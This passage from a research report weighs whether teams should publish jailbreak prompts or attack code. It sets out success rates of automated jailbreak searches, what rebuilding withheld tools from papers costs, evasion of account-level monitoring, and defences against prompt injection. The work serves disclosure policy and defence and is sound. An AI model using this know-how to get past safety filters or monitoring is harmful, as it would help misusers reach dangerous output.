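The test also shows that a simple program can turn static pieces into a search. FAR.AI's program combined them at random, without an attacker model or any feedback from the replies. About one in 16 of its combinations was still a universal jailbreak in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hard part was collecting the techniques and rewriting them to fit together, so the team's costs apply only to someone who has its toolkit. A research group that published a similar collection as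 plain text, ready to combine, would be releasing most of a tool, at least for use against weakly defended models.

Expertise greatly raised the success rate, to 77 percent of combinations on Grok 4.5, but it exposed largely the same weaknesses as random attacks. Across the ten pairings of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A misuser without the red-teamer's experience could partly compensate by running more random attempts.

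### What the tool adds

Someone with only a list of prompts needs them to work on models they weren't made for, while someone with the program can run it against whichever model and request they have in mind. Chu and colleagues tested several attacks both ways, so their figures allow a fairly direct comparison. In the table, the middle column gives the success rate of prompts made for Vicuna and reused on eight other models. The right-hand column gives the average success rate when the team attacked each of those eight models directly.

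| Attack | Prompts made for Vicuna and reused | Attack run on each model |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 40% | 63% |
| TAP | 54% | 64% |
| GPTFuzzer | 41% | 55% |
| LAA | 63% | 85% |

Running the program did better than reusing its prompts in every case, by 10 to 23 points. PAIR's reused prompts did no better than a plain question, so all of its gain came from running the program. LAA's reused prompts did about as well as fresh runs of PAIR or TAP. Publishing a good template may therefore help a misuser as much as publishing a mediocre program. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and several were small. The gap may well be wider on models whose developers actively block known prompts.

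A program can also run unattended. PAIR took about 700 minutes on average to attempt all 160 questions, or a little over four minutes each, so one copy running all day could attempt more than 300 requests. A trained attacker model can be even faster. AdvPrompter needed most of a day for training, but then wrote all 160 prompts in about 40 minutes, and anyone who downloads a trained copy can skip the training. However, its prompts succeeded on only 34 percent of questions, a lower rate than the plain questions achieved on the same models.

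Programs that adapt to the target's replies matter most against well-defended models. Timm and colleagues left them out of their study because running a separate search for every request would have cost too much, but they expect them to do especially well on the strongest targets, where static attacks stop improving. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* describes an attack that its developers believe is the first fully automated one to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for its Claude models.

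An attack program won't work forever either. Its attacker model may produce only a limited range of attacks, and developers can train their models on the kinds of prompt it tends to write. TAP, for example, did far worse against Gemini 3.1 Pro than against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in tests by He and colleagues.

### What holds a tool back

Running a search program takes some technical skill, money for the calls and an account with the provider. The account may be the hardest to keep. In the first round alone, FAR.AI's random search sent each model at least 40,000 requests about weapons or hacking, or roughly 630 for every universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5 and 2,200 for every one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A provider that looks at an account's traffic as a whole can easily notice so many requests and close the account.

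Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an extreme case because it uses hundreds of thousands of queries. Its developers report that the search triggers a relatively large number of flags, but that the finished attack is difficult to stop in a single conversation. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends "batch-level" monitoring, in which a company looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

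Attackers can get around this by spreading a search over several accounts, or by running it on a downloaded model, where nobody is watching, and sending only the finished prompts to the commercial model. But extra accounts take money and effort, and prompts developed on another model often fail to transfer, as the Vicuna results show.

Monitoring of this kind is much less effective against published prompts, because the research team has already sent the thousands of suspicious queries, probably with the provider's knowledge, and each reader sends only a few. When an attack needs an enormous search, such as one of 660,000 queries, few misusers could run it without losing their accounts, but any of them could paste the universal prompt it produces. A team that publishes that prompt and withholds the program may therefore be releasing the more dangerous of the two, at least until the developer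 blocks the prompt.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how reach and lifetime trade off. Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a published prompt, and that the developer blocks it after 14 days. Suppose also that only 50 people would manage to run the corresponding tool, but that it goes on finding new prompts for 180 days. Multiplying people by days gives a rough measure of misuse in person-days:

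prompt: 1,000 × 14 = 14,000 person-days

tool: 50 × 180 = 9,000 person-days

On these figures the prompt does more harm, even though the tool lasts almost 13 times as long. The prompt's total falls by 1,000 for each day sooner that the developer blocks it, so the two are equal if the developer takes nine days, and the tool does more harm if the developer is quicker. A team that warns the developer before publishing could bring the prompt's total close to zero.

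A person with the tool can also post the prompts it finds, which the example leaves out. If one of the 50 users posted three new prompts over the 180 days, and each again reached 1,000 people for 14 days, that would add 42,000 person-days to the tool's total, far more than the 50 users add by using the tool themselves.

Counting person-days also treats every person's day as equal. Someone running a program might make 300 attempts in a day, while someone pasting a prompt by hand might make ten. Most people who try a famous jailbreak are probably curious rather than dangerous. The 50 who take the trouble to install a tool could include a larger share of determined attackers or be mostly security researchers, and neither possibility is easy to check.

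### Subtracting what people could do anyway

These totals still overstate the harm, because some of the same people would have found another way. A release's marginal risk is the misuse it makes possible beyond what people could already do. This is the figure that matters for a decision about publishing, and it can be much smaller than the total.

A misuser has many alternatives to any one published prompt. *SoK* (2025) introduces a public dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Another prompt adds little to such a collection unless it works where the others no longer do. Misusers can also turn to open-weight models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said these were 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. And a misuser blocked by one company's safeguards can try a competitor's model, as FAR.AI stresses in its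 announcement.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that 800 of the 1,000 prompt users could get the same help elsewhere. The prompt's marginal effect is then 200 users × 14 days = 2,800 person-days. If 20 of the 50 tool users already have something just as good, the tool's marginal effect is 30 users × 180 days = 5,400 person-days, so the tool is now more harmful than the prompt. If another team would have released an equivalent tool 30 days later, the first release adds only 30 users × 30 days = 900 person-days.

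A runnable tool adds little if it closely resembles public ones and performs about as well, however much it can do on its own. PAIR, TAP and many similar programs are already available. Withholding code may also achieve less than it seems to, because skilled readers can sometimes rebuild a tool from the paper. Fang and colleagues' AI agents averaged 66.5 percent success on five attacks using the papers alone, and 86.3 percent when they also had the official code.

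How much a new prompt helps a misuser depends mostly on which model it breaks. FAR.AI's toolkit found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, so another one adds little for a misuser who has comparable software. A working universal prompt for Claude Fable 5 would save its readers a random search costing more than $14,200, or hours of expert work that most of them couldn't do. Davies reported that the time it took to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in half a year. As safeguards improve, fewer prompts work, but publishing one that does gives misusers more help.

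This value depends on whether the misuser could do the job equally well with an easier model that is available, such as Grok 4.5. For many harmful requests, they probably could. But a difficult task, such as finding an unknown software flaw, may require the most capable model. Jailbreaks were once thought to reduce the gain by making a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

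In FAR.AI's test, alternatives looked scarcest for biology, where random search produced no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Davies likewise reported that biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A new prompt or tool that worked reliably for biology would have fewer existing substitutes than one for most other subjects, and the main remaining alternative would be open-weight models.

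## How hard is it to rebuild a tool that its authors withheld?

A team that withholds its attack code usually still publishes a paper explaining how the attack works. Withholding the code achieves very little if a reader can rebuild the tool from the paper in an afternoon. If rebuilding it takes an expert several weeks, withholding the code keeps the tool from most of the people who would misuse it, at least for a while.

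Two papers from February 2026 seem to support opposite answers. Fang and colleagues reported that their system of AI coding agents, Jailbreak Foundry, rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of under half an hour each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that experienced engineers who tried to rebuild one of its attacks from the paper still had a lot of research to do.

### Eight attacks rebuilt without the code

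Jailbreak Foundry took 28.2 minutes on average, and at most 96, to turn a paper into a working attack program. Fang and colleagues then tested each program on the same target model as the original team, matching the other conditions as closely as they could. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This difference is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

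The agents could read the official code for 22 of the 30 attacks, so those results are weak evidence of how hard it is to rebuild a withheld tool. For the other eight, the agents had only the paper.

| Attack | How it produces prompts | Published success rate | Rebuilt from the paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordGame | One prompt per request | 96.4% | 95.7% | −0.7 |
| WordGame+ | One prompt per request | 91.9% | 93.0% | +1.1 |
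| HILL | One prompt per request | 92.0% | 87.8% | −4.2 |
| AIM | One prompt per request | 94.0% | 88.0% | −6.0 |
| PUZZLED | One prompt per request | 86.7% | 79.2% | −7.5 |
| SCP | Several attempts, ignoring the target's replies | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| TRIAL | Revises prompts using the target's replies | 73.0% | 75.0% | +2.0 |
| MAJIC | Revises prompts using the target's replies | 94.5% | 86.0% | −8.5 |

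The eight attacks rebuilt without official code fell short of their published success rates by about 4.5 points on average, while the 22 with official code exceeded theirs by about 2. A 4.5-point drop would matter little to someone intent on misuse, and all eight rebuilt attacks worked on at least three-quarters of requests.

Eight is a small sample, though, and two of the eight are variants from the same paper. Five write a single prompt for each request, so they aren't search programs. The targets, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are long out of date. The papers lacked usable code, but the researchers may not have been trying to make rebuilding difficult. A paper without code can still print its prompt templates in full, and Jailbreak Foundry's planning agent is told to read every appendix and copy any templates word for word.

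### The same attacks with and without code

Fang and colleagues also tested this more directly by having the agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the official code as well. The code raised the average success rate by about 20 points, but the benefit varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Lines of code in the rebuilt program | Published success rate | Points gained from having the code |
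|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 118 | 87.1% | 5.3 |
| ABJ | 501 | 82.1% | 5.2 |
| SATA-ELP | 665 (shared with SATA-MLM) | 48.0% | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 665 (shared with SATA-ELP) | 68.0% | 34.8 |
| GTA | 1,385 | 100% | 48.6 |

Having the code made little difference for the two attacks with the shortest programs and a very large difference for the longest. According to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly settled small choices that the papers had left open, such as default settings, the exact format of a prompt and what to do after a failed attempt, and rarely supplied a missing idea. Even without the code, the agents' version of SATA-ELP succeeded on 54.3 percent of requests, a higher rate than the original team reported.

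The 20-point average probably overstates how much having the code usually helps. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because the versions rebuilt with the code had beaten the published rates by the widest margins. Someone who wants to misuse an attack also doesn't need a faithful copy. GTA's success rate fell by about half without the code, but a program that works on half of all requests is still usable.

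A faithful copy of an old attack can also be useless against a new model. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on GPT-5.1, six never worked. The average success rate was 29.5 percent, and the best attack reached 94 percent.

*PixJail* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar system for image generators to rebuild 11 published attacks, seven with official code and four without, and got similar results. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 2.1 percent on average, and by 1.2 percent for the seven with code. If these are simple averages over attacks, the figure for the other four is about 3.7 percent. The targets were again old, mostly versions of the open-weight model Stable Diffusion.

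### What AISI held back

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the AISI attack described earlier, was cheap to run. It took 660,000 queries and about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and 800,000 queries and about $210 against OpenAI's.

AISI described the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* but released neither the code nor the strings that had beaten the two companies' classifiers. The paper prints one example from a much simpler test. According to the paper, the team also left out part of the method, including improvements to the attack's efficiency and stability, some hand-written jailbreaks used alongside it, and techniques for getting fuller answers. Both companies heard about the attack at least six weeks before publication. They had reproduced it with AISI's help and were working on countermeasures.

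The team then checked whether the omissions mattered by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public paper. They concluded that a successful version would need "substantial additional research and development".

This is a sensible test, but the published account is a single sentence. The team doesn't report how many engineers took part, how long they had, how far they got or what would have counted as success. The engineers could have given up after an afternoon or after a month. It's also unclear whether they could use AI coding agents, which in 2026 could make a large difference to the result.

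AISI also reported, in a post announcing the attack, that a researcher at a leading company had needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. This is only one person, but it is more informative than AISI's other evidence because we know that the attempt succeeded and roughly how long it took. It suggests that the omissions would stop an amateur and delay a capable, well-funded group. Someone without AISI's help would presumably need longer, though perhaps less than the months AISI spent developing the attack.

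An outside academic team released a public reimplementation in June 2026, four months after the paper. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test general chat models in African languages but not the two classifier systems, so this work doesn't show that outsiders can now repeat AISI's result.

CNAS has written that the attack began an era of easier jailbreak discovery. It gives two examples, universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. AISI, which has the full tool, found each in a matter of hours. Assuming AISI used the tool, the examples show what its owners can do with it, not what a reader of the paper can do.

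### Why AISI published at all

If the details were dangerous enough to withhold, AISI could have told the two companies and published nothing. The team gives three reasons for not doing so:

1. The attack exploits a basic property of defences that rely on classifiers, so no single patch will remove it, and everyone who builds such defences ought to know about it.
2. The central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar already.
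3. The work points to a specific improvement in defence, namely batch-level monitoring.

The first reason could also support not publishing, since attackers can keep using a method that nobody can patch. It supports publishing only when combined with the third, because defenders benefit from knowing about the problem if they can act on it.

The second reason limits what withholding can achieve. If sophisticated attackers will find the method anyway, withholding details mainly hinders everyone else. That may be enough because, as the team notes, Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who would struggle to implement an attack like this one. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026 even though the code was withheld.

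### Why both results can be right

Many jailbreak methods consist mainly of a well-chosen piece of text. Once a paper has described or printed that text, withholding the code does little to stop readers from rebuilding the tool. The core of DeepInception, one attack that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, is 18 lines of code.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking depends much more on details. The omitted material includes improvements to efficiency and stability, which a program needs when it makes hundreds of thousands of queries. A rebuilt version that worked but needed ten times as many queries would make 6.6 million against Anthropic's system, at a cost of about $3,300. Many misusers could afford that, but few could keep an account open long enough, because their accounts, unlike AISI's, could be banned.

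Mistakes are also easier to find in a simple attack. Someone who rebuilds a one-prompt method can run it on a few dozen requests and see right away whether it works. In a long search whose only feedback is whether each attempt was blocked, a faulty program may look much like a correct one that hasn't finished.

Not all search programs are hard to rebuild. TRIAL and MAJIC revise their prompts in response to the target, and the agents rebuilt both from their papers with modest losses at worst. PAIR's loop can be described in four steps. The difficulty depends on how much an attack relies on fine adjustments and on whether its authors published them.

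A team that wants withholding to work therefore has to edit the paper as well as keep back the code. Maple and colleagues take this view in their benchmark, and the material they would protect includes the procedures for transforming prompts and the detailed settings. They would still tell developers in general terms how the failure works.

Nobody seems to have tested the two results directly against each other by giving a coding agent the Boundary Point Jailbreaking paper. Fang and colleagues would have excluded that attack because they accepted only attacks with published results on either of two standard collections of harmful requests, and AISI's tests used different ones.

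### Better coding agents

Jailbreak Foundry's agents ran on models from 2025. Newer models should do better, but it is unclear how much of the remaining difficulty they can remove.

Some of the shortfall came from faulty programming. Fang and colleagues took the six attacks whose rebuilt versions fell furthest short and gave a different, longer-running agent one attempt to repair each. The average shortfall dropped from 16.2 points to 7.6. They conclude that the main problem was faulty implementation, and that working from a paper alone doesn't inherently limit how well an attack can be rebuilt. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less so because the agents had the official code for four of the six attacks.

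Fang and colleagues also tried replacing the model behind each agent with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. When Kimi did the planning, GTA's success rate fell from 100 to 46 percent, even with the official code available, while PUZZLED, a simple attack rebuilt from its paper, did slightly better than before. GTA reached 94 percent with no planner at all, so a bad plan may have hurt it more than the difficulty of the task did. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that complicated attacks need a stronger model, and each figure comes from a single run.

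Kimi did better as the programmer, and success rates in that role changed by −8.4 to +4.8 points. Companies that sell coding agents could train them to refuse this work, but someone planning misuse could then give much of it to an unsupervised open-weight model.

Rebuilding also gets easier with practice. Sheng and colleagues' system stores templates, failures and finished programs from earlier attacks, and this memory raised its code quality score from 8.16 to 9.10. In Jailbreak Foundry, shared components make up 82.5 percent of the average attack program, so the agents write only the rest. Fang and colleagues found that general-purpose coding agents often fail at this kind of task, so the 28-minute figure applies to someone who has their system. They have made the system public, though they acknowledge that it may make misuse easier. In slides for ICML, they described rebuilding from the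 paper alone as "still viable".

Even a better coding agent has to rediscover by experiment the details that a paper leaves out, and experiments on a commercial model use up queries and attract attention. Coding agents will probably shorten the programming much more than the experimenting. For an attack like AISI's, the delay would still be significant, but shorter than the several weeks that a researcher needed in early 2026 or before.

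Before publishing, a team can test how hard its tool is to rebuild by giving a coding agent only the draft paper and checking whether the resulting program works. The result would hold only until better agents arrived, but it would be more reliable than a guess.

### Working back from the outputs

If a team publishes the prompts that its program found, but neither the code nor a description of the method, a reader might still work out the method from the prompts. No published study appears to have tested this directly, but whether it works must depend heavily on the type of attack.

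A withheld tool should be easy to rebuild if the attack is built on a template, because the template is most of the tool. Fang and colleagues examined 50 prompts from one such attack, QueryAttack, and all 50 had the same structure. A reader could compare several of them to separate the template, which stays the same, from the parts that change with the request.

The prompts from a program like PAIR reveal less. A reader can see and imitate the scenario that finally worked on the target, but can't see the rejected versions or the rule for revising them. A full log of the run would show both, so publishing it would disclose much more of the method than publishing only the final prompts.

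The outputs of Boundary Point Jailbreaking probably reveal almost nothing about how they were found, since the team describes them as appearing random. AISI could have published the successful strings without revealing much about the search, though anyone could then have used them.

Publishing only static outputs hides an attack tool best when the tool runs a complicated search. It hides very little about a template attack, since a few examples are enough to reconstruct the template.

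## What do defenders lose when only static outputs are published?

A developer who receives a working jailbreak prompt can send it to the model to confirm the failure, add a block, and send it again to check that the block works. The developer can do all of this without the program that found the prompt. The program matters when the developer wants to know whether a slightly different prompt would still get through, or when someone else wants to check the research or repeat it on another model.

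| Release | What defenders can do with it | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts | Reproduce the failure, block it, train a classifier on it, recheck it after every update | See what an attacker would try after the block |
| Prompts with the model's replies | Also check whether the judge was right | Work out the success rate, because the failures are missing |
| Full log of a run | Also recount the successes and the calls | Repeat the attack on another model |
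| Description of the method | Recognise related attacks and plan a broader defence | Test anything without rebuilding the tool first |
| Runnable tool | Attack a patched system, a later model or somebody else's defence | Prove that a system is safe because the attack failed |

### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

Defenders can do a lot with only a few attack prompts. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example of it. In their method, a language model uses the example to generate up to 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then trains a classifier on the variants and on ordinary harmless queries, which keep it from learning to block everything.

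They tried this on six kinds of attack, including PAIR and Crescendo. With one example of each, the best version of the method cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6 percent, and of altered attacks, which the classifier hadn't seen, by 93.6 percent. Training on the examples alone left an average success rate of about 12 percent across both tests, and adding the variants lowered it to about 1.3 percent. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless queries than before.

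*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted the approach in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. It also shows that someone who submits tampered jailbreaks can corrupt a classifier trained on them, so prompts from a known research team are more useful to a developer than the same number from anonymous sources.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor's security staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, their own tests, online forums and recent research papers. They write a description of each technique and supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless, and the company retrains its filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human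 work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language with little training data.

The company reported these figures for its own product, and the system handles only single exchanges, so it wouldn't catch an attack like Crescendo that unfolds over a conversation. But the team also tested the filter on three published attacks it hadn't been trained on. Scores rose from 71–82 to 92–97 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

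Harmless prompts in the training data are important for keeping a filter from blocking legitimate requests. Before any updates, Sangfor's filter caught 97 percent of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67 percent of harmless ones. Retraining brought the false alarms below 2 percent without letting more attacks through. Neither a published set of successful jailbreaks nor attack code includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so developers have to write those themselves.

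The choice of examples also affects how well a defence handles unfamiliar attacks. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence trained on two or three of five attack methods. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected well against unfamiliar attacks, while training on PAIR and FlipAttack helped less. A team that publishes only static outputs can therefore help defenders more by choosing varied examples than by publishing hundreds of similar ones.

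All of this supports publishing prompts and withholding the code, but Peng and colleagues could measure their success only because they had the code. They tested the classifier on new jailbreaks, which they made by running all six attacks on new requests with an open-source collection of attack programs. A developer with only one example of each attack could have trained the same classifier but would have had no good way to measure how well it worked.

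Patching a jailbreak after it is found also has limits, whatever form the release takes. As Peng and colleagues point out, patching works only if the developer learns of the jailbreak quickly and each failure is fairly harmless. A block added the next day comes too late if a single reply can cause a disaster.

### Defences that pass the old tests

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests reveal little about how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The automated attacks were broadly search loops like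 those described earlier, with the scoring fitted to each defence.

Only two of the 12 are defences against jailbreaks. RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks, and the team's best attack beat it 98 percent of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on examples of attacks, failed every time.

The other ten deal with prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material a model reads for its user, such as an email. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on a fixed test, but the adaptive attack reached 96 percent. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case the team tried. Data Sentinel checks whether an input has distracted the model from a secret task, but the team could still redirect the model with over 80 percent accuracy.

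The team tested the remaining seven on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, using several underlying models. The fixed attack in these tests was a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
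| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, even with no defence, so someone relying on it couldn't have told whether any of the seven defences worked. Against the adaptive attack, Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped a fair amount, while PromptGuard made no difference. (The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks, so they aren't quite comparable with the rest.) Without an attack they can run, defenders may trust a useless defence or overlook one that helps.

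These attackers had some advantages over a real outsider. They had plenty of computing power, and against the filters they could see confidence scores, which a commercial provider wouldn't normally reveal. But they didn't need brute force, as the median successful attack in the AgentDojo tests took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

People did even better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a prompt-injection competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had one run of up to 800 queries. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the search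 beat the other two. Defenders who have the code would still need skilled people to test their systems properly.

Peng and colleagues found that training on old attacks works against variations fixed in advance, while Nasr and colleagues found that it doesn't work when attackers can adapt to the defense. Peng and colleagues did not rewrite their attacks after seeing the new classifier, and they acknowledge that attackers who learned how the system worked might find ways around it. A published prompt is useful because it helps the developer defend against a known attack, but it doesn't show how long that defense will last.

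Code helps with this only if somebody adapts it. Nasr and colleagues also criticise developers who test a defence by running a general attack such as TAP on a small budget without adapting it to that defence. Defenders who run a tool straight from a repository may therefore also be falsely reassured. Still, having the code saves them from writing the whole attack before they can adapt it.

Defenders can also use a running attack to improve training. According to Nasr and colleagues, image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when their developers generated new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they used. *DARWIN* (2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks by continuously training a filter on the output of an attack generator that keeps developing. The filter caught an average of 95.0 percent of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, more than any other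 filter in the study. However, Nasr and colleagues warn against trusting high benchmark scores.

Anthropic uses stored attacks and live ones for different purposes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared classifier designs on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, which takes little effort even when there are many options. Anthropic then paid people to attack the finished systems. Participants in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one version without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools. If Anthropic had stopped at the stored exchanges, or even at the bounty, it would have overestimated that version's strength.

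### Checking somebody else's result

A list of successful prompts can show that an attack sometimes works, but it can't confirm the success rate. A team that publishes 80 successes may have tried 100 requests or 1,000. Readers can't check the rate by resending the prompts, either. If an attack succeeds on 80 percent of requests, but each prompt it finds works only one time in five when resent, as Hughes and colleagues' prompts did, a reader who sends each prompt once will get harmful replies for about 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of the requests. The original claim would then look badly inflated even though it was true.

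Readers can use a full log to recount the result, and they can apply a different judge to the replies in it. *SoK* released 166,200 such records, with the outputs, verdicts and settings, and found that judging the same replies again could change the measured success rate, depending on what information the judge received. But when a team withholds the replies for safety, as it often should, readers lose the best check on its results that doesn't require code.

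Comparing methods fairly usually means running them again. *SoK* tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models with the same 100 harmful requests. Results changed with the helper model an attack used, and some models scored well only because they couldn't carry out the disguised request. Combining figures from separate papers wouldn't have revealed either problem, nor would it have allowed the equal-budget comparison by He and colleagues.

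Some defences can't be fully tested with stored prompts. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) proposes one that keeps learning during an attack. Testing it on stored prompts might show that it blocks them, but only a running attack can show what happens when both sides keep adjusting.

Static prompts are more useful for models released later. FAR.AI could compare four companies' models because it sent all of them the same 1,500 attacks. Developers also need to retest whenever they change a model or its instructions, which can take thousands of prompts each time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that a small set of queries can be enough to estimate how vulnerable a new model is, based on its resemblance to models already tested. Such an estimate covers only the attacks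 in the collection, so it would miss one that somebody develops for the new model.

### How a public test set loses its value

A test set works as a sample. If a model blocks 95 of 100 jailbreaks that its developer has never seen, it will probably block most others of the same kind. If the developer trained on those 100, the result mainly shows that the training worked. The score would be the same whether the model learned the general pattern or only learned to recognise 100 pieces of text.

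A filter can do much worse against new attacks than a static test set suggests. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used filter from Meta, on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it caught 72 percent. When they disguised the same requests with three attacks that the filter hadn't trained on, it caught 50, 20 and 12 percent. A test set of plain requests would not have revealed these drops, and neither would a set of old disguises once LlamaGuard's developers had trained on them.

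This can happen even if developers don't cheat. Public prompts get into training data when companies collect text from the web, and a conscientious safety team will deliberately train on every jailbreak it can find. That training makes the model safer, but it also makes the prompts less useful as a test. Ming and colleagues have published nine test sets for the threats they studied, and these will be most informative until other companies start training their filters on them.

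Cunningham and colleagues reduced the problem by testing only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Splitting the data by person is stricter than splitting it at random, because one person's jailbreaks tend to resemble each other. An outsider can't do the same with a public set, since only the developer knows what the model trained on. Keeping the set private, as MLCommons does, avoids the problem, but everyone has to trust whoever runs the test.

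A search tool can produce a new test set for every model, so it should stay useful longer than any single list of prompts.

### Who bears the loss

A team can withhold code from the public and still give it to the developers who need it. AISI helped Anthropic and OpenAI reproduce its attack before publishing, and Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for testing their classifiers. A large developer also depends less on outside material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic generates its own training data from written rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. For its latest system, the company could also draw on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

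This is a good answer for large developers. It is much weaker for everyone else, because a research team can brief two companies but not every firm that runs a filter. Small developers can still block known jailbreaks, as Sangfor does with descriptions and examples, but they lose the means to test their own defences against an attacker who adapts. Academics lose the ability to check and compare results, and outside auditors may have to rely on tests run by the companies they are auditing.

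Nasr and colleagues published their methods despite the risk of misuse for a similar reason. They argue that without capable public tests, people will go on deploying defences that only look strong. They also ask defence developers to publish their code so others can attack it. Publishing defence code would restore some of what outsiders lose when only static outputs are published, with less risk than publishing a new attack.

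Outsiders would still be at a disadvantage if attack code were published, because one of the team's strongest attacks used a closed model with no safety training, which few academics could obtain. Outsiders can also build on what is already public, as Nasr and colleagues did when they based their search attack on an open-source program for general optimisation. Defenders therefore lose little when a tool that resembles public ones is withheld, and releasing it adds little risk. They lose the most when the withheld tool finds failures that nothing else finds, but that tool would also be the most useful to someone planning to misuse it.

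### Gated release

A team can try to keep most of the defensive value by giving the tool only to people it has vetted or who accept conditions. The malicious-code prompt bank described earlier is already released this way. For a search tool, the conditions might limit which models users may attack, forbid them from sharing the code, and require them to report what they find.

Someone has to decide who gets access to the tool. The research team knows it best but may be slow to approve a rival who wants to check its results. A developer has a reason to refuse its critics. University affiliation is easy to verify, so a simple rule would tend to admit professors and turn away the independent red-teamers who find many of the jailbreaks. A government body or a non-profit could decide more neutrally if someone paid for the staff.

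Vetting also takes time. A month's wait would hardly matter to an academic comparing attacks, but code that arrived a month late would be useless to a company that updates its filter within a day. Teams can reduce this problem by publishing a few prompts and a description right away, after warning the affected developers, and requiring applications only for access to the code.

A tool shared only with approved recipients can still leak. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^n for n recipients. That is about 10 percent for 10 recipients, 39 percent for 50 and 87 percent for 200. The 1 percent is invented, but at any similar rate, access broad enough to serve most academics and small developers probably won't keep the tool secret for good. Restricting access could still be worthwhile, because if the tool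 takes a year to leak, it may be out of date by then and developers will have had time to prepare.

With a hosted service, the research team keeps the code, runs the attack on an applicant's system and returns only the results. The team would have to pay for the service, and applicants would have to expose unfinished defences to outsiders. More seriously, applicants couldn't tailor the attack to a new defence because they couldn't change the code. The team would have to do that skilled work for each applicant.

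## Does the record of real misuse show that the form of release matters?

There are few public accounts of real misuse, and most of the material in them came from criminals or hobbyists, not research teams. They still show how a method spreads as text and what changes when someone turns it into easy-to-use software.

### A tutorial that became a product

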